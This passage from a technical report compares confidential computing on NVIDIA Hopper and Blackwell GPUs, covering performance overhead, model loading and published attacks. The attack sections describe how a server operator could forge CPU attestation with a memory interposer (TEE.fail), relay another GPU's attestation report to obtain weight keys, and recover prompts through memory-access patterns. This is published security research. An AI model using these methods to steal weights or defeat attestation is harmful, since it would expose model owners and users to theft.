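They then ran a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 in vLLM, which uses graphs for parts of each step. CC mode lengthened a step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Dividing the difference by 12 microseconds per launch gives roughly 185 launches, which they say matches the number vLLM makes.

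The match is less exact than the paper suggests. In the paper's test program, CC mode added 3.7 milliseconds for 181 launches, or about 20 microseconds each. The paper also cites the same vLLM slowdown as an example of lost overlap, but the two causes can't each account for all of it.

Yin and Wang profiled Qwen3.6-27B on a B300 with 128 concurrent requests and found that CC mode reduced throughput by 26%. Almost all of the slowdown came from operations in which vLLM allocates new memory for six small pieces of data at each step and copies them to the GPU. These operations took 32 microseconds on average without CC mode and 1,389 with it. Yin and Wang attribute the increase to a fixed delay of about 330 microseconds for every crossing between the CPU and GPU.

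The 330-microsecond figure does not fit their other results. Six copies at 330 microseconds each would add 2 milliseconds to a step, but the steps in this test grew by 8.7 milliseconds. With synchronous scheduling, CC mode added only 0.36 milliseconds to the time per token, less than even two such copies would add, although the engine presumably still makes the copies. When they timed 32-byte copies from the GPU in isolation, each took 40 microseconds in CC mode, compared with 17 normally.

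More likely, the slow copies spent most of their time waiting. If a copy has to wait for work already queued on the GPU, the profiler counts the wait as part of the copy. This would explain why changing the schedule removed nearly all of the delay. Yin and Wang say they inferred the 330 microseconds from timings inside the VM and did not trace the driver or the copy engines.

They also claim to have ruled out launch overhead, but one of their two arguments doesn't support this, because the chain of 96,000 multiplications ran as a single CUDA graph that the CPU had to launch only once. Their other argument is that turning graphs off slowed the model equally in both modes. With vLLM, however, Verma and Drean found that running without graphs added 25–35 percentage points to the overhead. They also measured launch times on a B300, which rose from 7.4 to 26 microseconds. According to NVIDIA's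 2026 post, slow submission of work is often the larger factor in inference.

Launches and blocked copies probably both add overhead, but in different situations. If each step keeps the GPU busy for a long time, the CPU can send launches ahead, so launch delays don't slow the GPU. With a small model or few requests, the GPU finishes early and waits for the next launch. Blocked copies most affect engines that rely on overlapping copies with computation. Nobody has yet traced both in the same run to measure how much each contributes.

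Launches also seem to be the main reason communication between GPUs is slower in CC mode. Verma and Drean found that the mode adds 10 to 15 microseconds to a small exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Hopper has a similar delay even though it doesn't encrypt NVLink, so encryption can't explain most of the delay on Blackwell.

### Why a faster chip can lose a larger share

A fixed delay takes up a larger share of a shorter step. Take a model that makes 185 launches per step, with an extra 12 microseconds for each and no chance to hide them:

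*185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms*

If a GPU takes 20 milliseconds per step, a delay of about 2.2 milliseconds makes each step 11% longer and reduces throughput by 10%. On a GPU twice as fast, which takes 10 milliseconds per step, the same delay makes each step 22% longer and reduces throughput by 18%.

The faster GPU is still better for the customer, since it takes 12.2 milliseconds per step in CC mode and the slower one takes 22.2. But a company that upgrades and looks only at the percentage overhead could easily conclude that confidential computing has become less efficient.

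Yin and Wang saw this pattern within the Blackwell generation. The same model and engine lost about 10% on the RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, though the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM. Verma and Drean suggest planning for a loss of about 14% on busy Hopper servers and 25–30% on busy Blackwell ones with an engine that isn't adapted to CC mode.

Blackwell's losses are larger partly because its arithmetic is faster and partly because CC mode slows its launches more. According to Verma and Drean, launches take 3.5 times as long in CC mode on Blackwell but only about twice as long on Hopper. The overhead also doubles when a Blackwell GPU switches from single-GPU to multi-GPU mode, which doesn't happen on Hopper. Asad and Grunseid found the same increase and measured about 31 microseconds per launch with eight GPUs. At that rate, 185 launches would take 5.7 milliseconds, more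 than half of a normal 10-millisecond step. Verma and Drean don't know the cause but expect Nvidia to be able to fix it.

Software can reduce the number of launches on any GPU. If each launch adds 12 microseconds, using larger graphs to cut launches from 185 to 5 would reduce the added time from 2.2 milliseconds to 0.06 milliseconds, which is less than 1% of even the shorter step.

### Training

CC mode slows training more than well-tuned serving. When Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s with bf16, a common two-byte number format, CC mode made each training step 13% longer. The increase was 11% for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. With FP8, a one-byte format meant to save time, the first model's steps took 24% longer in CC mode. Even without CC mode, FP8 was slightly slower than bf16 in this setup, so the 24% figure may not apply to better-tuned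 FP8 training.

Verma and Drean found larger losses when they fine-tuned models on eight GPUs. When they updated all the weights, confidential computing reduced throughput by 18% for Gemma 4 31B on H200s and 21% for Llama 3.3 70B on B300s. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the loss was 32% on the H200s and 30% on the B300s. LoRA requires less calculation per step but nearly as much communication, so communication takes up a larger share of the time.

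Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire slowdown in training to encrypted traffic between GPUs. That can't be true of training in general, because the H200s slowed just as much without any NVLink encryption. Slow launches and transfers to and from the CPU probably account for much of the slowdown.

### Loading a model

Before a server can answer anything, it has to load the model's weights onto the GPU. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, which takes up 59 GiB, in CC mode with several programs:

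| Loading method | B300 | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's default | 287 s | 287 s |
| Default with 8 threads | 57 s | 67 s |
| fastsafetensors, a faster loader | 36 s | 37 s |
| Eight reusable CUDA contexts | 20 s | 20 s |
| The same, with contexts prepared in advance | 8.4 s | 8.8 s |

The last two methods gain speed by using several secure contexts. Opening and closing eight of them takes about 9 seconds, so the fastest version opens them before loading begins and closes them in the background afterward.

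The drop in loading time from 287 to 8.4 seconds helps anyone who has to restart a confidential server, but it doesn't show how much CC mode slows loading. At the 11.3 GB per second that one context can reach on the B300, encrypted transfer of the weights would take only about 6 seconds. The default loader must have spent most of its time on something else, such as reading the files piece by piece and waiting for each small transfer. Yin and Wang don't give a loading time without CC mode, so readers can't tell how slow the default loader would have been with it off.

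### What the chip contributed

The large drop in serving losses came from software. Asad and Grunseid saw the throughput loss on one B200 fall from more than a third to almost none on the same hardware. Some of the improvement carries over to older GPUs. When Yin and Wang applied their worker-thread idea to an H200, throughput in CC mode rose by 6–7%.

The clearest contribution of Blackwell's hardware is encrypting NVLink traffic, which Hopper left readable. This encryption can slow the serving of a large model by as little as 1.5–3%. The hardware added a new protection rather than making an existing one faster.

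Software can't remove all of the remaining slowdown. Encrypted NVLink has somewhat less bandwidth, the switches can't help with exchanges between GPUs, and bulk transfers to and from the CPU will stay slow until TEE-I/O works. For now, customers have to check whether their serving engine includes the patches. Verma and Drean expect Nvidia to move some of the fixes into its driver, which would help unpatched engines.

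## Which attacks does Blackwell leave open?

A Blackwell server is still open to attacks on its CPU, which handles the model weights before the GPU does. In 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to steal secret keys from the encrypted memory of server CPUs, and the processors in current Blackwell servers are among those affected. Published work on Nvidia's own protections has exposed much less, but the most detailed independent study tested only a Hopper GPU.

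### What a dishonest host can learn from an H100

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, published the first version of that study, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* is the 2026 revision. The researchers, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, looked at an H100 from the position of an operator who controls the host's software but doesn't open the server. They identified six paths that carry data between the confidential VM and the GPU:

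| Path | What the host can see or change | What it could do with this |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Queue headers and pointers | Follow the driver's activity; perhaps reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | How long each transfer takes | Tell large transfers from small ones |
| Reports of memory faults | A pointer that moves with each fault | Count the faults |
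| Unified virtual memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU memory automatically | Queue pointers and completion signals of the channel that sets it up | Watch the setup, and perhaps interfere with it |
| Memory wiping | The wipe commands and completion signals | See when the GPU wipes memory; fake a completion signal |
| CUDA programs, including their weights | Unknown, because the code is closed source | Unknown |

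The customer's data stayed encrypted on the five paths that the researchers could inspect. The leaks concern what the driver and GPU are doing. For example, when a command is long enough to fill more than one slot in the queue, the host can infer its type with high accuracy. Timing gives only a rough indication of transfer size. Among 4,394 transfers recorded over the life of one VM, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but size made little difference among the smaller ones.

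The weakness in memory wiping deserves more attention because CC mode relies on wiping to keep one customer's data from the next. The driver signs its wipe commands, so the host can't alter them unnoticed. But SEC2, the security processor that carries them out, can only decrypt and verify data, not encrypt it, so its "finished" signals reach the driver unprotected. A host that forged one might make the driver treat memory as clean too early. The researchers report no theft of data this way, and the GPU still wipes its memory at each reset.

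Software could close most of these leaks. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and pointers, and either making commands take constant time or adding random delays. SEC2's inability to encrypt may be harder to fix. The researchers don't know why it can't, and if the limit is in the hardware, Nvidia would have to give the job to another part of the GPU or change the chip.

The paper doesn't mention a reply from Nvidia to these findings. The researchers did notice one improvement in newer drivers, though they don't present it as a response to their report. Older drivers signed wipe commands with a key that another channel also used, and newer ones have two keys just for wiping. One of these is not yet used, and the researchers suspect that Nvidia may eventually encrypt the wipe commands with it.

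Gu and colleagues discuss Blackwell mainly in terms of its expected features. They report that Hopper and Blackwell still used the same encrypted bounce-buffer method in version 590 of the driver, so many of the leaks probably exist on Blackwell too. SEC2 may matter even more on Blackwell, because the driver's code suggests it can also start the GPU System Processor there. But Gu and colleagues ran no experiments on a Blackwell GPU, and Asad and Grunseid tested only speed.

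### Stealing keys from CPU memory

A confidential VM's encrypted memory sits in ordinary modules that plug into slots on the motherboard. In 2025, three groups of results showed what an attacker can do with an interposer between a module and its slot:

| Attack | Tested on | What the device does | What the attack exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Third-generation Intel Xeon, DDR4 memory | Records traffic | Keys protected by Intel SGX |
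| Battering RAM | Third-generation Intel Xeon, DDR4 memory | Redirects memory addresses | Read and write access to memory protected by SGX |
| TEE.fail | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5, DDR5 memory | Records traffic | An Intel attestation key; signing keys inside an AMD confidential VM |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole VM. TEE.fail matters most for GPU servers because it also works against TDX and SEV-SNP, the two technologies Nvidia's confidential mode depends on.

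All of this is possible because the CPU encrypts memory differently from the way the driver encrypts messages to the GPU. Intel uses a method called AES-XTS, which for each 16-byte block computes

*C = AES_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T*

where *P* is the data, *C* is the ciphertext and *T* is a value that depends on the memory address. Unlike the IV in AES-GCM, *T* doesn't change from one write to the next. If the CPU writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the wires both times.

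Someone recording the traffic can therefore recognize repeats without knowing the encryption key. Repeats reveal little about data with many possible values, which probably includes model weights. They reveal much more about data with only a few possible values, because the attacker can build a dictionary matching each ciphertext to its plaintext. Some cryptographic software reads from a small table in an order that depends on a secret key, so the pattern of repeats reveals that secret key.

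In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain why Intel accepted this weakness. Earlier versions of SGX, on PC processors, encrypted the same data differently each time, but they could protect only 512 MB of memory. The simpler method raised the limit to 1 TB, which a server needs.

The researchers built their interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An earlier study had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) puts the time needed at three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, puts it at about 15. The attacker must have physical access to the server and control of its operating system kernel. The need for kernel control would stop most burglars but not the server's operator,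 who already has it.

On Intel, the attack exposed the key used to authenticate a machine's attestation reports, even though the machine was fully patched and had Intel's highest trust status, UpToDate. With this key, the researchers could sign a report claiming that any computer was running any software. According to the forum post, they forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification at the highest trust level.

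The AMD result is narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential VM on a Zen 5 processor. AMD added Ciphertext Hiding to these processors, which stops the host's software from reading a VM's encrypted memory but can't stop a device attached to the memory itself. The researchers don't report stealing AMD's own attestation key, so their AMD result threatens secrets inside a particular VM and not the whole attestation system.

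### Why a stronger GPU doesn't help

Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running programs without any TEE protection. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own, so they didn't have to forge a report or steal the GPU's key. They attacked two applications built on dstack, which Yin and Wang used to launch confidential VMs on their B300 server.

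The borrowed report worked because the operator had already forged the CPU's report. Normally the developer can trust the driver to check the GPU's identity, because the CPU's report shows which software is running. If that report is forged, the operator can run any software, including a program that forwards the verifier's requests to a real GPU elsewhere. The fresh random number in each request doesn't prevent this, since the operator can forward that too.

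Suppose a developer releases the key to its weights once the CPU and GPU reports pass verification. The operator can present an ordinary program as a confidential VM by submitting a borrowed GPU report and a forged CPU report that lists the approved software. Both reports pass, so the key broker sends the key to the operator's program, which decrypts the weights. The attack works without loading the weights onto a GPU, so encrypted NVLink and the firewall around GPU memory don't protect them.

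Each Nvidia GPU has its own certificate, so a developer might detect the borrowed GPU by accepting only particular GPUs in particular servers. But an operator who owns one of those servers already has the right GPU and needs to forge only the CPU's report.

Besides the attestation key, an attacker could target the driver's session keys for the GPU, which sit in the VM's memory. Extracting them would let the attacker decrypt the traffic in the bounce buffer. Chuang and colleagues didn't demonstrate this, and whether it works would depend on how the driver's code handles those keys. TEE-I/O wouldn't solve the problem, even without the flaws in IDE, because the CPU would still determine which GPU is trusted and would keep the VM's data in the same memory modules.

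*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes TEE.fail as defeating the protections of all three chipmakers. That description needs some qualification for Nvidia, because the attack didn't read any GPU's memory, but the distinction matters little to someone trying to protect weights.

Most Blackwell servers appear to have an affected CPU. Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth-generation, fifth-generation and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Nvidia's DGX B200 has fifth-generation Xeons, the generation that the researchers attacked, and the B200 server in Asad and Grunseid's tests had Xeon 6 processors. AMD's EPYC 9005 processors are Zen 5.

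### How the CPU makers responded

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the underlying problem in existing processors. Intel responded that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says a microcode update can't change the memory encryption engine. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also puts the attack out of scope and promises no mitigation. Fixing the problem would require encryption that doesn't produce the same ciphertext when the same data is written again, which probably means a new CPU.

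Intel's newer processors have a partial defense against Battering RAM. According to Intel, fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 processors with performance cores offer a memory mode with cryptographic integrity checks, which helps against attacks that redirect addresses. Intel doesn't claim that the mode stops a device that only records traffic. An integrity check can't detect such a device because it doesn't change any data.

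The remaining defense is to know where the server is. Intel advises customers to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and says an owner can use platform certificates to show which machines it controls. Chuang and colleagues describe two similar measures that some blockchain projects are adopting. One verifies that a machine is in a secure cloud data center. The other accepts reports only from a list of individual CPUs in known locations, so a key stolen from any other machine is useless.

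These measures suit a developer who rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears outsiders. They help much less when a developer ships weights to a customer's building, because the list of approved CPUs would include the ones the customer can attack.

### Attacks on the CPU that need no physical access

Other recent attacks need only control of the host's software. *TDXRay* (2026), a paper from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google, shows that a malicious host can recover users' prompts from a VM protected by Intel TDX. Before a language model processes a prompt, software on the CPU splits it into tokens by looking up pieces of the text in a table. The host can't read the table entries, but it can observe which parts of memory the software accesses. The researchers could reliably reconstruct a prompt from a single recording of these accesses.

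The attack exposes prompts, not weights. It happens before the text reaches the GPU, so Blackwell makes no difference to it. According to *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says developers can prevent such leaks by following its guidance for writing software inside the VM. That leaves the fix to whoever maintains the tokenizer. The paper accepts that software can help in the short term by hiding which memory a program accesses, but it calls for Intel to improve TDX itself.

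With Fabricked, an attack on AMD processors, the operator of an affected server could get much the same result as with TEE.fail without attaching anything to the memory. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that a malicious cloud host could use it to read a confidential VM's memory and forge attestation reports. The attacker needs control of the motherboard's firmware, which AMD already treats as untrusted because cloud providers control it. That firmware is supposed to lock the settings that route memory traffic, but a malicious version can leave them unlocked.

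AMD has been able to patch some other flaws. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes how a malicious hypervisor can corrupt a value that a program inside the VM uses to keep track of its work, and AMD has released mitigations. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that might let an attacker with physical access run code on the security processor that manages SEV-SNP. AMD also considers this attack out of scope, yet it released firmware updates in December 2025 as an extra defense, so scope alone can't explain why it responded differently to TEE.fail. Fixing firmware on machines already in use is easier than replacing their memory encryption engines.

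### Rowhammer and Nvidia's security bulletins

Rowhammer attacks access some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. Two attacks from 2026, GPUBreach and GPUThor, use this method on Nvidia GPUs. Researchers demonstrated them on older workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. Data-center GPUs such as the Hopper H100 and H200 and the Blackwell B200 and B300 use HBM, which is built differently, so the results don't show that these chips are vulnerable.

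CC mode also makes such an attack harder to launch, because the attacker has to run code on the GPU and a confidential VM doesn't share its GPUs with other customers. Someone who could already run code inside the VM would have easier ways to steal the weights. The RTX PRO 6000 would be a better subject for a follow-up test than a B200. It is the Blackwell product closest to the cards in these experiments, since it uses GDDR7, a later version of the same kind of memory.

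Nvidia's recent security bulletins describe several flaws in the equipment around the GPU. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) from September announced a software update for the management controllers in DGX and HGX servers. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* reported patches for those servers and for Nvidia's networking products. The most serious flaw those patches addressed was in BlueField network processors and could let an attacker manipulate data, though no attacks had been reported at the time.

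One flaw specifically affects Blackwell servers. *CVE-2025-33242*, an entry in the Vulners vulnerability database, describes a weakness in a microcontroller, apparently part of the ConnectX-8 network hardware, in HGX and DGX B300 systems. An attacker could use it to tamper with data or stop the system from working. The attack is complex and requires high privileges, which an operator would normally have.

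None of these bulletins describes a flaw in CC mode, GPU firmware or NVSwitch. CC mode already treats the management controllers and network hardware as untrusted, so a bug in them alone shouldn't expose a confidential VM's weights. An outsider might still use such a bug to gain some of the operator's powers. On a shared Blackwell server, those powers include control of the NVSwitch routing tables, which customers can't verify.

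### Opening the GPU package

Someone who tapped the connection between the GPU's processor and its HBM could read the weights and the working data of each conversation. Gu and colleagues note that GPU memory may also hold keys that protect data in transit. The GPU's access-control firewall wouldn't stop a probe, because it checks only requests that arrive through the GPU's normal connections.

Gu and colleagues call such attacks "highly impractical in real-world scenarios". TEE.fail's interposer fits into a slot made for removable memory modules, whereas HBM connects to the GPU through thousands of tiny contacts sealed inside the package. An attacker would have to expose and tap those contacts while the GPU kept running, because losing power erases the memory.

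This judgment has not been tested, and TEE.fail is a reason for some caution, since it made tapping CPU memory far cheaper than earlier work had estimated. A similar drop in cost seems unlikely for HBM, because TEE.fail used cheap second-hand tools made for standard memory modules. But a government or large company could afford to ruin many GPUs if the weights were valuable enough. Only encrypting the memory would remove the risk, and that would probably require new hardware in the GPU.

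Blackwell may already have such hardware. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100 introduces HBM encryption, but they couldn't test a B100 because no cloud provider offered one in CC mode at the time. Yin and Wang's test of B300 memory found an unexplained slowdown, which could be a sign of encryption but is too weak to confirm it. Until Nvidia confirms that Blackwell encrypts its HBM, developers should assume that it doesn't.

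The usual argument for leaving GPU memory unencrypted doesn't apply to the RTX PRO 6000, because its GDDR7 chips are soldered to the circuit board around the GPU instead of sharing a package with it. An attacker could reach their connections without opening the GPU. Tapping them would still be much harder than adding a device to a memory slot, because the signals are very fast and the chips aren't removable. A developer planning to put valuable weights on these cards should ask Nvidia whether the memory is encrypted.

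## Which Hopper limits needed a new chip?

A Hopper limit needed a new chip if no change to the firmware, driver or applications could have removed it at a usable speed. The test includes speed because software can do almost any kind of encryption if it is allowed to run slowly. For a model split over several GPUs, a usable speed is one that still makes the extra GPUs worth paying for.

By this test, Hopper needed new hardware to encrypt the links between GPUs, to access a confidential VM's private memory directly, and to encrypt the GPU's own memory. Most of its other limits came from software.

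| Limit | Remedy | Where the remedy sits | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable traffic between GPUs | Encryption at close to full link speed | GPU chip | Working on HGX B200 and B300 |
| No way to divide a server between customers who each need several GPUs | Encrypted links and fixed partitions | GPU chip and host software | Worked for two-GPU VMs on a B300 server; some software packages don't allow it |
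| No direct access to the VM's private memory | TEE-I/O | GPU, CPU, firmware and operating systems | Not in use in the tests of May and June 2026 |
| Unencrypted GPU memory | Encryption between the GPU and its memory chips | GPU chip | Present on the RTX PRO 6000; unconfirmed on the B200 and B300 |
| One confidential VM per server | Support for several VMs with one GPU each | Nvidia's software | Removed on Hopper in August 2025 |
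| New encryption keys only after a restart | Automatic key replacement | Nvidia's software | Removed in Hopper's single-GPU mode; in August 2025, still missing from Protected PCIe and from Blackwell |
| Lost overlap between CPU and GPU work | Copies on a separate thread | Serving engine | Patches exist, but not every engine has them |
| Slow model loading | Several secure channels at once | Loading program | Worked in tests on Blackwell |
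| Secure copies handled one at a time | Parallel channels now, TEE-I/O later | Applications or driver; later the whole server | Remains on Blackwell |
| Customers can't verify the switches' routing | Attested Fabric Manager or signed routes | Host software, perhaps the switch chips | Remains on shared Blackwell servers |

### What the new chip added

NVLink encryption most clearly needed a new chip, because Blackwell has encryption hardware built into its links and Hopper apparently doesn't. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced in March that it had put encrypted NVLink into production on HGX B200 servers, with Intel's TDX protecting the CPU side. This is the company's own claim, but it is consistent with independent tests on the same chip.

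In a guide to its GB200 systems, NVIDIA says that Blackwell's protection over NVLink provides "confidentiality and integrity", which would mean that the hardware detects tampering as well as hiding the data. The guide doesn't explain how, so the statement suggests but doesn't confirm that NVLink messages carry authentication tags.

Dividing a server between several customers' confidential VMs also depends on the new chip, although Fabric Manager could already split a server's GPUs between ordinary VMs before Blackwell. On Hopper, a host that kept control of the switches might have redirected unencrypted traffic to its own GPUs. That is probably why Nvidia gave all the switches to a single VM in Protected PCIe mode. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, so leaving the switches with the host is less dangerous.

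Nvidia has also added memory encryption to at least one Blackwell product. According to its August 2025 release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts transactions between the GPU and its external memory. This helps protect data in the memory chips exposed on the card's circuit board. A driver update could hardly have done the same for Hopper, because the GPU would have had to encrypt or decrypt every memory access in software. The notes contain nothing about memory encryption for the B200, which is weak evidence that its HBM remains unencrypted.

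TEE-I/O also needed a new GPU. Nvidia calls Blackwell the first GPU capable of TEE-I/O, which implies that Hopper can't gain it through an update. But replacing Hopper with Blackwell isn't enough to get rid of the bounce buffer, because the rest of the server has to support TEE-I/O too.

### Could Hopper have encrypted NVLink in software?

Nvidia's abandoned 2023 plan would have used Hopper's copy engines to encrypt traffic between GPUs, so encrypted NVLink on Hopper was possible in principle. Nvidia never published how slow it would have been, so the figures below are estimates.

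NVIDIA lists NVLink bandwidth on an eight-GPU Hopper server as 900 GB per second per GPU, counting both directions, so each GPU can send 450 GB per second. No published test measures how fast a Hopper copy engine can encrypt on its own, but the speeds that Yin and Wang measured between CPU and GPU can serve as a proxy.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, split over eight GPUs so that each holds a slice of every layer. With activations of 16 KB per token, each GPU sends about 28 KB per token in every exchange. For a 1,000-token prompt and 160 exchanges, that comes to

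*28 KB × 1,000 × 160 ≈ 4.5 GB*

The calculation itself takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, or two per parameter per token. If each GPU manages 400 trillion operations per second, eight of them need about 44 milliseconds. Assuming that the GPUs don't calculate while they exchange data, the time for the whole prompt is

*44 ms + 4.5 GB ÷ transfer speed*

| Transfer speed | Where the figure comes from | Share of link speed | Estimated time for the prompt |
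|---|---|---|---|
| 450 GB/s | Unencrypted NVLink on Hopper | 100% | 54 ms |
| 55 GB/s | Unencrypted PCIe transfer on an H200 | 12% | 126 ms |
| 40 GB/s | Best encrypted transfer from a B300, with many processes | 9% | 156 ms |
| 10 GB/s | Encrypted transfer on an H200 with one CUDA context | 2% | 494 ms |

Processing the prompt would take two to nine times as long. The copy engines might be faster than these figures suggest, because the CPU's encryption software limited the speed of the encrypted transfers. But to keep the slowdown below 25%, the engines would have to encrypt about 190 GB per second, more than three times what PCIe can carry. Nvidia had little reason to build them that fast when they mainly moved data over PCIe.

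Delay would slow answer generation more than low bandwidth would, because each exchange during generation carries only 28 KB per request. Yin and Wang measured an extra 23 microseconds for tiny copies from GPU to CPU. If each exchange took that much longer, 160 exchanges would add 3.7 milliseconds to every token.

A developer could also try to avoid the copy engines by encrypting the data on the GPU's ordinary compute units before sending it. Each GPU would then have to encrypt the 4.5 GB it sends and decrypt the 4.5 GB it receives. To stay within the same 25%, it would need to process about 670 GB per second. Asad and Grunseid measured 13.9 GB per second on one CPU core, so matching that rate would take about 48 cores, and the GPU's compute units lack the AES instructions that make a CPU core so fast. The compute units would also have to stop working on the model while they encrypted. This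 method would protect only the data that passes through the modified communication software, so data that a program read directly from another GPU's memory would still travel unencrypted.

The estimate depends heavily on how the developer splits the model. A developer can use pipeline parallelism, which gives each GPU ten whole layers instead of a slice of every layer. The activations then cross NVLink only seven times, as each GPU passes them to the next. For the same 1,000-token prompt, these transfers would take about 11 milliseconds in total, even at 10 GB per second. Each answer takes longer because the GPUs work on it one after another, but a server with many requests can keep all the GPUs busy.

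So Hopper could probably have offered encrypted links fast enough for some jobs. That fits the description on Nvidia's forum of the unencrypted mode as a trade-off between performance and security. Nvidia chose the unencrypted mode, which suited models split across all the GPUs. Most developers serve large models on a single server this way.

For those models, the new chip made a large difference. On the assumptions above, software encryption would have cut the speed of Hopper's links by roughly 88–98%, whereas Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 11–18% for copies between Blackwell GPUs. The gap is also growing, because the links get faster with each generation. Blackwell doubled NVLink's speed to 1.8 TB per second per GPU, and VentureBeat gives 3.6 TB per second for Rubin, so software encryption would have to double its speed each time to avoid falling further behind.

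### What software could fix

The best evidence that a Hopper limit was in software is a fix that runs on Hopper. There have been two such fixes. One added support for several confidential VMs on one server. The other used separate threads for copies, which restored some of the lost overlap on an H200.

The case is slightly weaker for model loading, because Yin and Wang tested their fastest loader only on Blackwell. The loader needs eight CUDA contexts, and even Hopper's first general release allowed more than that. The loader should therefore work on Hopper too, although loading times may differ.

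Key replacement came to Hopper's single-GPU mode before it came to Blackwell, so a newer chip can lag behind an older one. Nvidia warned that a program in Protected PCIe mode will crash if it runs out of initialization vectors. A program would never use all 2⁹⁶ of them in practice, so the driver probably uses only part of each vector to count messages.

Secure copies between the CPU and GPU are still slow on Blackwell. NVIDIA's 2026 post with the speed comparison, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, lists reduced CPU-to-GPU bandwidth as one of two main sources of overhead. A driver that spread the encryption over more CPU cores could presumably speed up copies on both generations, even before TEE-I/O is ready.

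The host's control over the switches is a newer limit, which came to confidential computing with Blackwell's shared servers. A software update could let customers attest Fabric Manager, but signing or locking the routing tables may require new switch chips.

### Why Grace Blackwell is an exception

According to Nvidia's lists of supported hardware, its largest Blackwell systems, the GB200 NVL72 and the newer GB300 NVL72, don't offer confidential VMs. Each rack connects 72 Blackwell GPUs through NVLink and uses 36 of Nvidia's own Grace CPUs instead of Intel or AMD processors.

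Nvidia's 2026 post lists only the RTX PRO 6000, HGX B200 and HGX B300 as Blackwell products with CC mode. It omits the GB200, even though Nvidia's GB200 guide advertises confidential computing. The supported GPUs in Nvidia's draft documentation for confidential containers don't include any Grace system either. A developer who needs more than eight tightly connected GPUs therefore can't use them in one confidential system on Blackwell.

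The Grace CPU is the most likely cause. Nvidia's confidential VMs need a CPU with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, and Grace, an Arm processor, has neither. Nvidia's 2025 white paper no longer lists Arm's confidential computing technology as an alternative.

Ordinary VMs do work on Grace systems, which strengthens this explanation. NVIDIA's release notes for version 580 of its data-center driver list both the GB200 and the older GH200, which combines Grace with a Hopper GPU, among the products that a host can assign to a VM. Google also rents out GB200 and GB300 racks as VMs, according to IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026). So a host can assign the GPUs to a VM, but these VMs lack the CPU's protection against the host.

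Nvidia's *Support Matrix* for its data-center software lists the GB300 NVL72 as "bare metal only", meaning customers run their software without a hypervisor. Nvidia gives no reason there. Ordinary VMs run on closely related systems, so the label probably reflects what Nvidia supports for its data-center software rather than a hardware limit.

Two other sources contradict Nvidia's lists. In the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user learned that Nvidia's small Grace Blackwell desktop computer doesn't support confidential computing. The user asked whether this was true of all Grace Blackwell chips, including the GB200, and was told that the limit was specific to the small one. *Secure AI*, a marketing page from the server maker Supermicro that covers both the HGX B300 and the GB300 NVL72, advertises support for confidential VMs. But the forum reply may refer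 only to the GPU, and Supermicro may mean only the HGX B300. Neither source describes a working confidential VM on a Grace system, so Nvidia's lists are the better guide.

A different CPU might not have been enough either. Grace connects to its two GPUs through NVLink-C2C, a 900 GB per second link that replaces PCIe between them. Nvidia would also have to protect this link, and a 10 GB per second bounce buffer would waste most of its speed. The rack also contains many separate computers, so a job that used all 72 GPUs would need a group of confidential VMs that could verify one another and share keys for the NVLink traffic. Nvidia hasn't said publicly which of these problems kept Grace Blackwell off its lists.

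### What Confidential Bare Metal gives and demands

On October 21, 2026, Nvidia announced Confidential Bare Metal, which doesn't use a confidential VM. According to Sina's news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), it lets developers of frontier models run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by cloud providers and other companies. Hardware isolation and attestation are supposed to protect the model and the data.

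NVIDIA says on its product page that AI labs and model owners "operate and verify the environment themselves". The developer gets the whole machine and runs its operating system, while the company that owns the machine is outside the trust boundary. In a confidential VM, the CPU protects the developer's software from a hypervisor that someone else controls, but on bare metal the owner has no hypervisor on the machine.

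The developer takes on much more work in return. It has to rent dedicated machines, install and update all their software, and check each machine before sending it any weights. That check has to cover the boot firmware, because the owner could otherwise hand over a machine with hidden changes. The developer must also trust the operating system, where a serious bug could expose the weights.

This arrangement suits a lab that serves its own model on rented hardware. It doesn't help a lab that ships its weights to a customer who wants to run the servers, since whoever runs a bare-metal server can read what is on it. The lab could still put its model in the customer's building, but it would have to run the machines itself.

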